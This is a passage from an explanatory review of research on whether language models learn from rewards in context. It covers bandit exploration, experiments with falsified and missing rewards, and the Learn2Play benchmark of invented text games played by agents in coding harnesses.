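The smallest model had a cruder problem, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They wrote artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards, much like the copier in the earlier example with A and B. The 27-billion-parameter model chose that action 14% of the time and followed the rewards instead, though greedily.

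To test whether the largest model knew how to explore, the researchers asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the arm with the highest UCB score 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it chose the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal action 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. The researchers call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

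The "greedy" action is the arm with the highest UCB score among those already tried, so it differs from the optimal action only when the highest-scoring arm is untried. The gap is therefore more specific than its name suggests, since the model worked out that it should try a new arm but chose one it had already tried.

When the software tried every arm once before handing over control, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB, which suggests that it could use information well enough once it had some. But fifty rounds are too few to show whether the model would return to a good arm that gave a poor result by chance on its first pull, and trying every arm once doesn't ensure that it would.

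Schmied and colleagues then trained the weights of the smaller models with reinforcement learning. Regret fell, and the smallest model tried more arms, although it still explored less than it should. They repeated the training on Tic-tac-toe because other researchers had found that leading models barely beat a random opponent at it. Against random play, the smallest model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game. Against a strong search program, it went from nearly always losing to drawing on average. It played well only if the prompt listed the legal moves. Tic-tac-toe involves sequences of moves, so the benefit of training isn't confined to bandits.

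### What newer models do better

The models in these experiments are all several generations old, and newer models no longer show some of the same failures. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploitation and exploration separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* and later extended the work to GPT-5 models.

In the simplest exploitation test, the prompt contained a raw list of rewards from five arms, and the model had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long lists, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. GPT-4 therefore struggled with raw histories at least partly because it had trouble counting, a problem newer models have overcome.

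Contextual tasks remained harder. In one, two numbers on a screen determined the reward for each of two buttons. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but worse than linear regression, a standard way to fit a straight-line relationship to data. In another, the contexts were objects in a room, the actions included eating the food or leaving, and the rewards didn't follow a straight line. Linear regression still found the best action 70% of the time, much more often than GPT-5.2, even when the researchers shortened the history to the most relevant cases.

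This weakness may not matter much in practice, because a model that can run a regression doesn't need to approximate one by reading the data. With a tool for running Python code, the older GPT-4 outperformed GPT-5.2 on the two-number task. But the tool doesn't guarantee good results, since GPT-4o did worst of all in the room task with it. The GPT-5 models didn't have the tool in these tests.

In the exploration test, the model had to suggest a few promising options from an enormous set, such as films for a particular user or titles for a research paper, and UCB then identified the best suggestion. The models did this well. With ten films to choose from, the average reward was 735 using suggestions from Mistral-7B and 570 using films picked at random. But this task draws on what the model knows about films and users, and doesn't show that the model would go back to an option that had been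 unlucky. Because Harris and Slivkins tested exploration and exploitation separately, their results also don't show how well GPT-5 models would play a complete bandit.

Other comparisons suggest that reasoning before each choice helps models explore, within limits. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that reasoning raised the models' directed exploration (choosing an arm because little is known about it) to human levels when payouts stayed fixed. When payouts changed over time, the models explored less effectively than people. Changing payouts make the problem harder because an arm rejected long ago may since have become the best.

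*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates gathering evidence from using it. In its game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and each of the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily blocked, and is scored only on naming the unusual button at the end. People succeeded in about 61% of games and the best models did about as well, while a perfect player would succeed in 67.8%.

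Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, and the difference was significant in all but one case. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average and the loss from poor presses by only 3.0.

The best strategy here is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most suspicious, so greed can't explain this result. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The remaining weakness is therefore broader than a reluctance to try new things. Models have become better at using evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect. GPT-5 is no longer a current model either, but researchers still treat exploration as an open problem. *DORA Explorer* (2026) proposes a way to improve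 exploration without training, and it still measures suffix failures and compares its results with UCB.

### The names of the options

UCB makes the same choices whether the arms are called A and B or "Heaven" and "Hell", but a language model may not. In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung measured how much the names matter, using three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version the rewards had no randomness, so pulling each arm once was enough to identify the best one.

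In some games the arms were named with random codes such as "f4tjo5", and in others with ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), emotional adjectives or realistic descriptions. These descriptive names either matched the rewards or were misleading, with the names of the best and worst arms swapped. The prompt was based on the most successful one from the 2024 experiments and included a summary of past rewards.

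The table shows regret in a game about recommending clothes, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB's regret was 0.15 regardless of the names used.

| Model | Random codes | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
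| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

When the arms were labeled with random codes, Qwen3 explored about as well as UCB. When the worst arm was called "Highest", Qwen3 chose it most of the time and OLMo chose it essentially every time. Each condition had only ten runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. Gemini usually checked all the arms and was much harder to mislead, although realistic clothing descriptions still increased its regret nearly fourfold.

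It is reasonable to try an arm called "Highest" first. The mistake is never checking the others, which would have taken only two rounds. When the names were helpful, Qwen3 and OLMo beat UCB by relying on their priors and hardly exploring. A model tested only on sensibly named options could therefore get an excellent score without being able to learn from rewards.

The sign of the reward also affected exploration. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the averages became −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, even though the differences between the arms stayed the same and UCB would make the same choices as before. The models apparently took a negative number as a sign that something had gone wrong, whereas a reward of 25 looked acceptable even when another arm would have given 75.

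Warning the models that the names might be misleading made them explore slightly more, and also telling them to explore had a much larger effect. Both changes usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, so the prompt writer has to judge in advance whether the names can be trusted.

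## Experiments that falsify or remove the reward

If rewards cause a model to improve, false rewards should slow the improvement or send the model in the wrong direction. Researchers first tried something similar with ordinary in-context learning (ICL), where the prompt contains labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". They replaced the labels with wrong ones, and the surprising early results influenced how people interpret experiments with false rewards.

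### Wrong labels in ordinary examples

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 labelled examples of a task and replaced every label with one picked at random. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and most models still did much better than with no examples. Because some random labels are correct by chance, the researchers also tried using only wrong labels. On multiple-choice questions, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples, but on classification tasks it lost nearly 10 points.

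The examples helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned new tasks, if learning means working out how inputs relate to labels, but that they had learned in a looser sense by adapting to the format and type of text.

Larger models followed the labels in their examples more closely than small models did. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every example label in tasks with two possible answers, so a model that follows the examples should get most questions wrong by the normal standard. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Training a model to follow written instructions weakened its ability to follow reversed labels. *Symbol tuning*,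 which trains models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, restored that ability, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023).

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models gave to each answer, which can change even when accuracy does not. When true labels helped a model, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. They suggest that the 2022 experiments missed much of this because they used few examples, mostly small models, a coarse measure and some tasks on which the models were close to guessing. They also showed that models could learn to tell which of two people had written a private message, something the models could not have known from training. But the models never became as confident with reversed labels as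 with true ones, and examples near the end of the prompt had more influence than earlier ones.

Small models still struggle with reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their predictions on film reviews matched the reversed labels about half the time, no better than guessing. Labels are therefore least likely to matter when a small model sees only a handful of examples, and the same may be true of rewards.

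### Four versions of the same history

Kwon and colleagues at KAIST ran the corresponding experiment on direct ICRL. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made 50 attempts at each of 80 Python exercises, 40 from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+, and 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Its prompt contained earlier attempts with true, flipped, random or no rewards. For programming, the prompt held at most ten attempts, chosen at random from all those so far.

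The model did clearly better with any of these histories than without one. It improved about as much with random or missing rewards as with true ones. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards, but still much better than with no history. The researchers repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and got a similar result.

The table shows how much higher the final score was with true rewards, along with 95% confidence intervals. The programming figures are in percentage points of tests passed, and ScienceWorld scores ranged over about 80 points.

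| Tasks | Compared with random rewards | Compared with no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | +3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | +2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. On HumanEval+, true rewards could raise scores by as much as 13 points and the experiment might still not have detected the gain. The paper reports no significance test for flipped rewards, the condition most likely to reveal an effect.

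Flipping the numerical rewards made no visible difference, perhaps partly because they were numbers. In another ScienceWorld run, the researchers replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", and flipped words led to worse performance than true ones. The scores were also useful to the software for selecting which attempts to include in the prompt. On the programming problems, a prompt with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one with the lowest-scoring attempts.

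### The same attempts with different rewards

To stop false rewards from changing the later attempts as well, Kwon and colleagues collected five attempts at each problem in advance and gave the model the same five under every condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming collection, making 360 pairs of a problem and a model. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- The model did not improve with true rewards, compared with having no history.
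- It improved, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well as true ones.
- It improved, and true rewards did better than both random and flipped ones.

| Model | No improvement | Improved regardless of reward | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
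| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 pairs (3.9%) were reward-sensitive. The last three models, which could reason before answering, benefited from old attempts much more often than the others but were hardly more sensitive to the rewards.

The number 14 is suspiciously low, though. If rewards had no effect and no two conditions ever tied, true rewards would come first out of three in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49, by chance. Unless true rewards did harm, there must have been many ties, which the sorting rule counts as "improved regardless of reward". For example, if a model passes every test under all three conditions, true rewards cannot score higher than the other two. The five attempts may also have had identical scores on some problems, in which case the rewards would not have shown which attempt was better.

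The 3.9% therefore does not measure how much rewards help. When the researchers applied the same rule to the longer runs, in which attempts accumulated, the reward-sensitive group accounted for half of the improvement on MBPP+. That figure is also noisy, because it is based on only three runs per problem, but it is far from 3.9%.

### Repeating an attempt because it is there

Kwon and colleagues also measured how much likelier a model becomes to write an attempt again because the prompt contains it. For an attempt τ from a set M of ten attempts at problem q, they calculated

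Δ(τ) = log π(τ | q, M) − log π(τ | q, M without τ),

averaged over the tokens of τ. A positive value means that the model is more likely to reproduce the attempt when it is in the prompt. They did this for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts, and they also sampled programs to see how often the model really repeated them. Two programs counted as the same if they had the same structure after standard clean-up.

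| What the prompt contained | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Repeats of worst | Repeats of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but this attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the model the worst attempt, without any reward, raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token, making each token about 1.5 times as likely on average (e^0.416 ≈ 1.5). The effect was smaller for the best attempt, perhaps because good programs were already fairly likely under the model.

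Rewards changed these values in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. True rewards made the model less likely to repeat the worst attempt and more likely to repeat the best, and flipping an attempt's reward reversed this. The researchers emphasize that the changes were small. Showing a reward instead of none changed Δ by at most 0.058, about 14% of 0.416.

That percentage depends on the comparison. A test that swaps rewards, like the one with A and B at the start, compares true rewards with flipped ones. For the worst attempt, the difference is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. When the researchers flipped all ten rewards, Δ rose to 0.494, which raises the share to 32%. Exposure still had the larger effect, but the reward's effect was about twice the headline figure. For the best attempt, adding the true reward raised the repetition rate by more than showing the attempt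 did (1.2 points against 0.7). But these rates are rough. An appendix gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with a flipped reward, so a difference of one point is weak evidence.

Position had a much larger effect on how often the model repeated the best attempt. Moving that attempt to the end of the prompt raised its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% according to the appendix). Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward. But moving the worst attempt to the end raised its rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%, so position alone can't explain the results. The model must have distinguished the two attempts either by their rewards or by the quality of their code. Putting the best attempt last with a false low reward would show which, but the paper doesn't report this test.

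The model often repeated earlier attempts even when the prompt discouraged it. With only the problem in the prompt, 16.3% of its programs matched one of the ten attempts, compared with 30.5% when the prompt also included the attempts and their true rewards. Changing every reward to zero lowered the rate to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%. Adding a written reflection to the attempts lowered it much more, to 18%.

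Reasoning also seems to have helped the model choose what to repeat. When it wrote a short thought before its program, it repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. This result, which appears only in the appendix, suggests that the model had information about quality that it did not use when it answered immediately. The researchers did not repeat this test with flipped rewards, so the information may have come from reading the code rather than from the rewards.

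In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to repeat mistakes. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. On the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong solution and to 25% with two. The models' new solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong one than solutions they wrote from scratch. Telling the models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The effect was much smaller in stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on one set of competition problems with or without a wrong solution, and lost about 4 points on another.

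### Shuffled and corrupted attempts

Kwon and colleagues then changed the attempts themselves. They shuffled the middle steps, mixed pieces of different attempts together, or inserted a random token that stopped the program from running. They also tried attempts at other tasks, and random actions or code. These are the average scores of Qwen-3.5-9B:

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
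|---|---|---|
| New attempts, made without a history | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from an earlier learning run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Same, with steps shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Same, with pieces mixed | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Same, with an error inserted | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

The first two rows are evidence against the idea that the model was learning from its rewards. Attempts from a learning run were no better as examples than attempts made without any history, though they should have been if the model was learning.

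The researchers also conclude that the form of an attempt matters but its content doesn't, as long as it is a real attempt at the same task. The evidence for this is weaker. Their example of mixing alternates lines from two correct programs for the same problem. The resulting program doesn't run, but it contains nearly everything a programmer would need to write one that does. A program with one stray token is even easier to repair. When the researchers actually removed the content, by using random code, the score fell by more than half.

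The ScienceWorld results contradict the claim that the history must come from the same task. The model scored −43.0 with attempts at another task in context and −42.2 with its own history, a difference far smaller than the standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. The researchers note that different ScienceWorld tasks share many actions and situations, so the model may have used both histories as a guide to how the simulator works.

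The negative averages are also hard to interpret. The simulator normally scores progress from 0 to 100, but a fatal mistake can bring a penalty of −100. An average near −40 therefore depends heavily on how often the agent made such a mistake, and is a poor measure of how well it did the science. The agent also had to read several long transcripts with their total scores, then answer with a single action in at most 32 tokens, without writing down any reasoning. This restriction may help explain why it ignored the scores.

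### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Kwon and colleagues argue that direct ICRL is a special case of ICL, in which rewards matter as little as labels did in the 2022 experiments, and that it isn't reinforcement learning. The first claim seems right for the gains they measured. If an improvement is just as large with random rewards, the rewards didn't cause it, so it isn't ICRL by the definition used here.

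Insensitivity to rewards doesn't neatly separate in-context learning from reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, can also improve language models when the rewards are random. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that this happens mostly on tasks the model is already good at. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of one model trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one improved more than the other. In both kinds of learning, a capable model can apparently improve without useful feedback by drawing on skills it already has.

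Other experiments with hidden or falsified feedback had different results. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes a system in which one model writes instructions for another after reading earlier instructions and the accuracy each achieved. Hiding the accuracies made the new instructions worse, even though the earlier instructions were still listed from worst to best, which revealed their ranking.

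The classification experiments by Monea and colleagues are a closer comparison because they used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models in the KAIST study. Without true feedback, their simplest method did not learn, but the results for Stochastic ICRL are more mixed. On a task with 150 categories, accuracy started at 24.6%:

| Past attempts in the prompt | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only correct ones | 81.4% |
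| All, with true feedback | 58.2% |
| All, with reversed feedback | 44.8% |
| All, without feedback | 38.8% |

The model gained 34 points with true feedback and still gained 20 when the feedback was reversed. The prompt did not list the 150 categories, so even a wrong answer could remind the model of a category name that would be right for a later question. Min and colleagues found the same benefit in examples with random labels. Meaningless category names removed this benefit and left the reward as the model's only clue to a good answer, which may be why it then learned nothing without feedback.

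### Why the two studies of rewards disagree

Song and colleagues found that performance fell when they set every reward to zero, on ScienceWorld as well as on the Game of 24. The KAIST study found almost no effect from false or missing rewards on ScienceWorld. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model on ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B |
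| Rewards in the ScienceWorld prompt | After each action, plus a total | Total for each attempt |
| Change to the rewards | All set to zero | Flipped, random or removed |
| Main measure in this test | Best attempt so far | Current attempt |
| Other tasks | Puzzles with a score per step, writing | Programs with one score each |

The choice of measure could by itself produce much of the disagreement. Suppose that true rewards raise the chance of success on each attempt from 2% to 4%, and that attempts are independent. An experiment that measured success on only the current attempt, across 40 tasks, would almost certainly miss this difference. But over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64% to 1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 87%, which is much easier to detect.

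When Kwon and colleagues set all the rewards to zero, the model repeated the best attempt 1.7% of the time, about as often as when it saw no rewards (1.8%). Zero rewards may also do more damage than missing ones, but these similar rates are little evidence of that. The study measured only repetition with zero rewards and did not report how well the resulting programs worked.

The results may also differ because the rewards carry different amounts of information. A score after each step shows the model which steps to keep. A program that passes 40% of its tests gets a score of 0.4, which doesn't show which line is wrong, and a capable model may learn more by reading the program. If so, both results could be correct for their own tasks.

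The effect of model size is harder to judge. The KAIST study used six small or mid-sized models and acknowledges that it did not test very large ones. The experiments with reversed labels and wrong solutions suggest that stronger models would make better use of rewards. But GPT-4.1 mini isn't a large model either, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### An experiment that could settle it

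A decisive experiment would use the same models and tasks throughout and vary only the rewards. The experimenter would collect a set of attempts at each task, including good and bad ones, and keep it fixed. The model would then make one new attempt after seeing the set with its true scores, with the same scores shuffled among the attempts, or with no scores. Shuffling is better than setting everything to zero because the prompt contains the same numbers and looks equally encouraging. The share of the improvement that comes from the rewards would be

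(Y_true − Y_shuffled) / (Y_true − Y_0),

where each Y is the average score of the new attempt and Y_0 is the average without any history.

The experimenter would measure this share with one score per attempt and with one score per step, in each case with and without written reasoning. The tasks should include one in which the model can't judge its own attempts, such as guessing the abstract of an unpublished paper within a fixed number of words. At least one model should be among the strongest available.

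Detecting a small average effect of true rewards would take many more tasks than either study used. The confidence intervals for MBPP+ imply that the effect varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 400 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points, although more attempts at each problem would reduce the number.

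If the share stayed near zero even with step scores, reasoning and a hidden answer, Kwon and colleagues would be right that the model is mostly imitating. A large share with a single score per attempt would support Song and colleagues. The share could plausibly be small for programs, which a model can check by reading, and large for hidden answers, which it can't.

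## New games whose rules must be discovered

A model that plays a well-known game better on its fifth attempt than on its first may have learned from the earlier attempts, or it may have recalled text about the game from its training data. A no-memory control only partly rules out the second explanation. A model without records can recall the same text, but the record of an earlier episode can make recall easier, for instance by including a room described in a published solution. The model would then improve because of its records without inferring anything from them.

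*EvoTest* (2025) introduced the Jericho Test-Time Learning benchmark, in which an agent plays one text adventure for several episodes in a row and its total scores in each episode form a learning curve. Between episodes, an update rule uses the agent's current configuration and its record of play to produce the next configuration. The paper's own method, also called EvoTest, rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and a small program that extracts important facts about the current situation. The games come from Jericho, a collection of existing text adventures that includes Zork. This is a weakness of the benchmark, because players have been publishing maps and full solutions to such games for decades.

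*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful test so far of whether language models can learn an unfamiliar game without changes to their weights. The team invented 20 games for it instead of using published ones. Two of the researchers had also worked on EvoTest.

### Twenty invented games

All the games are played in text. The player reads a description of the situation, picks from a list of permitted actions, and reads the result. The player is not told the rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. The same actions always have the same results, and each episode ends with an automatic score.

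Ten of the games are fixed, so the player faces the same situation in every episode. The other ten are re-shuffled, so the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. In Poisoner, for example, the player chooses dishes for a king from a menu that changes between episodes, but the king's tastes stay the same.

The five hardest games last ten episodes and the others last five. Each agent plays every game in three trials, with no memory carried between them. Li and colleagues convert the scores to percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible result where they could establish it and an estimate otherwise. Each of the five hardest games counts three times as much as any other game, so together they make up half of the overall result.

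### Learning gain and learning slope

The benchmark measures improvement in two ways. Let y_t be the average score in episode t across the three trials, and let T be the number of episodes. The learning gain compares the last k episodes with the first k:

gain = (y_{T−k+1} + … + y_T)/k − (y_1 + … + y_k)/k,

where k is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game. The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores, in points per episode:

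slope = Σ(t − t̄)y_t / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average episode number.

In one trial of GemForge, a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Claude Opus 5 used the EvoTest method and scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. For this single trial,

gain = (83 + 83)/2 − (46 + 81)/2 = 19.5,

slope = (−2×46 − 1×81 + 0×83 + 1×83 + 2×83)/10 = 7.6.

The best possible score in GemForge is 791, so on the percentage scale the gain is about 2.5 and the slope about 1.0. The agent found one small improvement and then no more, which one could not tell from the slope alone.

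Both measures can also undervalue a fast learner. A player who scores 0, 80, 80, 80, 80 has learned the game after one episode and gets a gain of 40 and a slope of 16. A player who scores 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 gets a gain of 60 and a slope of 20, despite doing worse in three episodes and better in none. A player who does perfectly from the start gets zero on both measures. The gain can therefore be interpreted only alongside the average score.

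### Playing with and without a memory

In the no-memory control, the prompt includes the record of the current episode but nothing from earlier ones. The simplest alternative adds the complete records of earlier episodes, and the software drops the oldest only when the records no longer fit in the prompt.

| Model | Gain without memory | Gain with raw records | Average score without memory | Average score with raw records |
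|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 | 31.9 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 | 36.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 | 30.5 | 37.3 |

The models improved only when they had memory. For Kimi K3 and Opus 5, the difference in gain with and without memory is about five or six times its standard error, estimated from the variation between trials. Because the games are new, this is good evidence that the models learned something about them from the records.

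The no-memory control matters most in the re-shuffled games, where later episodes can be easier. In Haunted Inn, which gets new guests in every episode, Kimi K3 had an average gain of 50.0 without memory and 49.6 with raw records, so its gain with records is not evidence that it learned from them. On the same game, Opus 5 gained 12.5 without memory and 45.0 with it, so its records probably helped.

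Memory has a smaller effect on best scores than on average scores, because the best of several attempts can be well above the average even without learning. This is also why best-of-N is a necessary baseline. Without memory, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9, but its best attempts at each game averaged 54.7. With raw records, its best attempts averaged 63.3.

### Raw records or written lessons

Li and colleagues also tested four methods that process the records before reusing them. Reflexion adds written lessons, as in its earlier experiments on household tasks. ReasoningBank extracts a few reusable pieces of reasoning from each episode, whether it succeeded or failed. EvoTest works as described above. Agent Workflow Memory extracts sequences of useful steps, but only from successful episodes. These are the learning gains:

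| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Reflexion | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| EvoTest | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

The results suggest that raw records are a strong baseline that more elaborate methods don't reliably beat. The paper emphasises that raw records can beat these methods, as they did with Kimi K3, where they had the highest gain and the highest best score. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest had the highest best score, 66.1, followed by Reflexion with 64.8, while raw records reached 60.9. With GPT-5 Mini, Reflexion had the highest best score and EvoTest the highest gain. Many of these differences are too small to trust. For example, the gap in gain between raw records and Reflexion with Kimi K3 is 2.1 points, with a standard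 error of about 3.6.

Agent Workflow Memory, which discards failures and rewrites successes as workflows, did poorly with all three models. Discarding failures helped in the bandit experiments by Monea and colleagues, but in a game with hidden rules, early successes are rare and a failure can be the most informative event. Rewriting the successes may also have contributed to the poor results.

EvoTest's result with Kimi K3 shows that a small gain doesn't necessarily mean the agent learned little. The agent averaged 48.0, the same as with raw records, but gained only 1.8. It must have played fairly well from the early episodes, either because it learned very fast or because EvoTest's way of choosing actions helped before there was anything to learn from.

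### The software around the model

The methods above call the model once for each action and update its memory in a fixed way. Coding agents are more flexible. The model can look up old records when it wants to, write and run programs, and carry out several actions at once. The software that makes this possible is called a harness. Li and colleagues tested 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and two of them also in harnesses made by their own developers. This is a selection of the results:

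| Model | Harness | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
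| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Among the models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max the highest gain, although Qwen's lead in gain is well within the noise. Changing the harness made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 17 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode, more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were not tested in their developers' harnesses, so their results may well understate what they can do. Better results did not always cost more. Opus 5 cost an estimated $2.57 per episode in OpenCode and $0.65 in Claude Code.

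A flexible harness seems to help only a model that can make use of it. Moving from raw records to OpenCode nearly doubled Opus 5's gain but barely changed Kimi K3's (16.9 and 17.1). GPT-5 Mini did much worse in OpenCode than with the simple methods, and its best score of 34.0 was below the 48.7 it reached with no memory.

Part of the learning in these systems happens in programs that the model writes. In Model Auditor, the player probes an unknown machine and has to predict its outputs. In one trial, Opus 5 started using a program to search for the machine's coefficients in episode 4. In episode 5, it added Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving systems of equations, to check whether any other solution fitted the data. It scored 100 in both episodes. The model's weights stayed fixed, but it used programs to test its hypotheses, which is very different from a network adapting in a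 single pass.

### New surroundings, same rules

A player who faces the same situation in every episode can get better by memorising which actions worked. To see how much of the learning went beyond this, Li and colleagues took the ten re-shuffled games and also ran them with a single situation that repeated for ten episodes. They compared the learning slopes:

| Agent | Same situation repeated | Situation changes |
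|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation was repeated but was among the slowest to improve when it changed. Opus 5 kept most of its rate of improvement when the situation changed. The comparison has no margins of error, so the small differences mean little, and the changed situations may have differed in difficulty from the repeated one. Still, every agent improved when the situation changed, which it could not have done just by replaying old actions.

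By the tenth episode of SynergyCorp, a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 had worked out which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferences. When it met new bosses, it often chose the right action immediately, and it scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and reached the 30-action limit with a score of 67. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84.

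In three episodes of one Poisoner trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the menu kept changing and the king had rejected dishes in that position before. In another trial, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and saltiness.

### Failed gems and badly housed guests

GemForge has three tiers of gems. Players make each tier by combining pairs from the tier below, starting with raw materials, but most pairs turn into worthless slag. Only two recipes lead to the third tier. In one OpenCode trial, Opus 5 tried a combination that failed, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and treated its list of recipes as complete. It then repeated a plan worth 426 of the possible 791 points.

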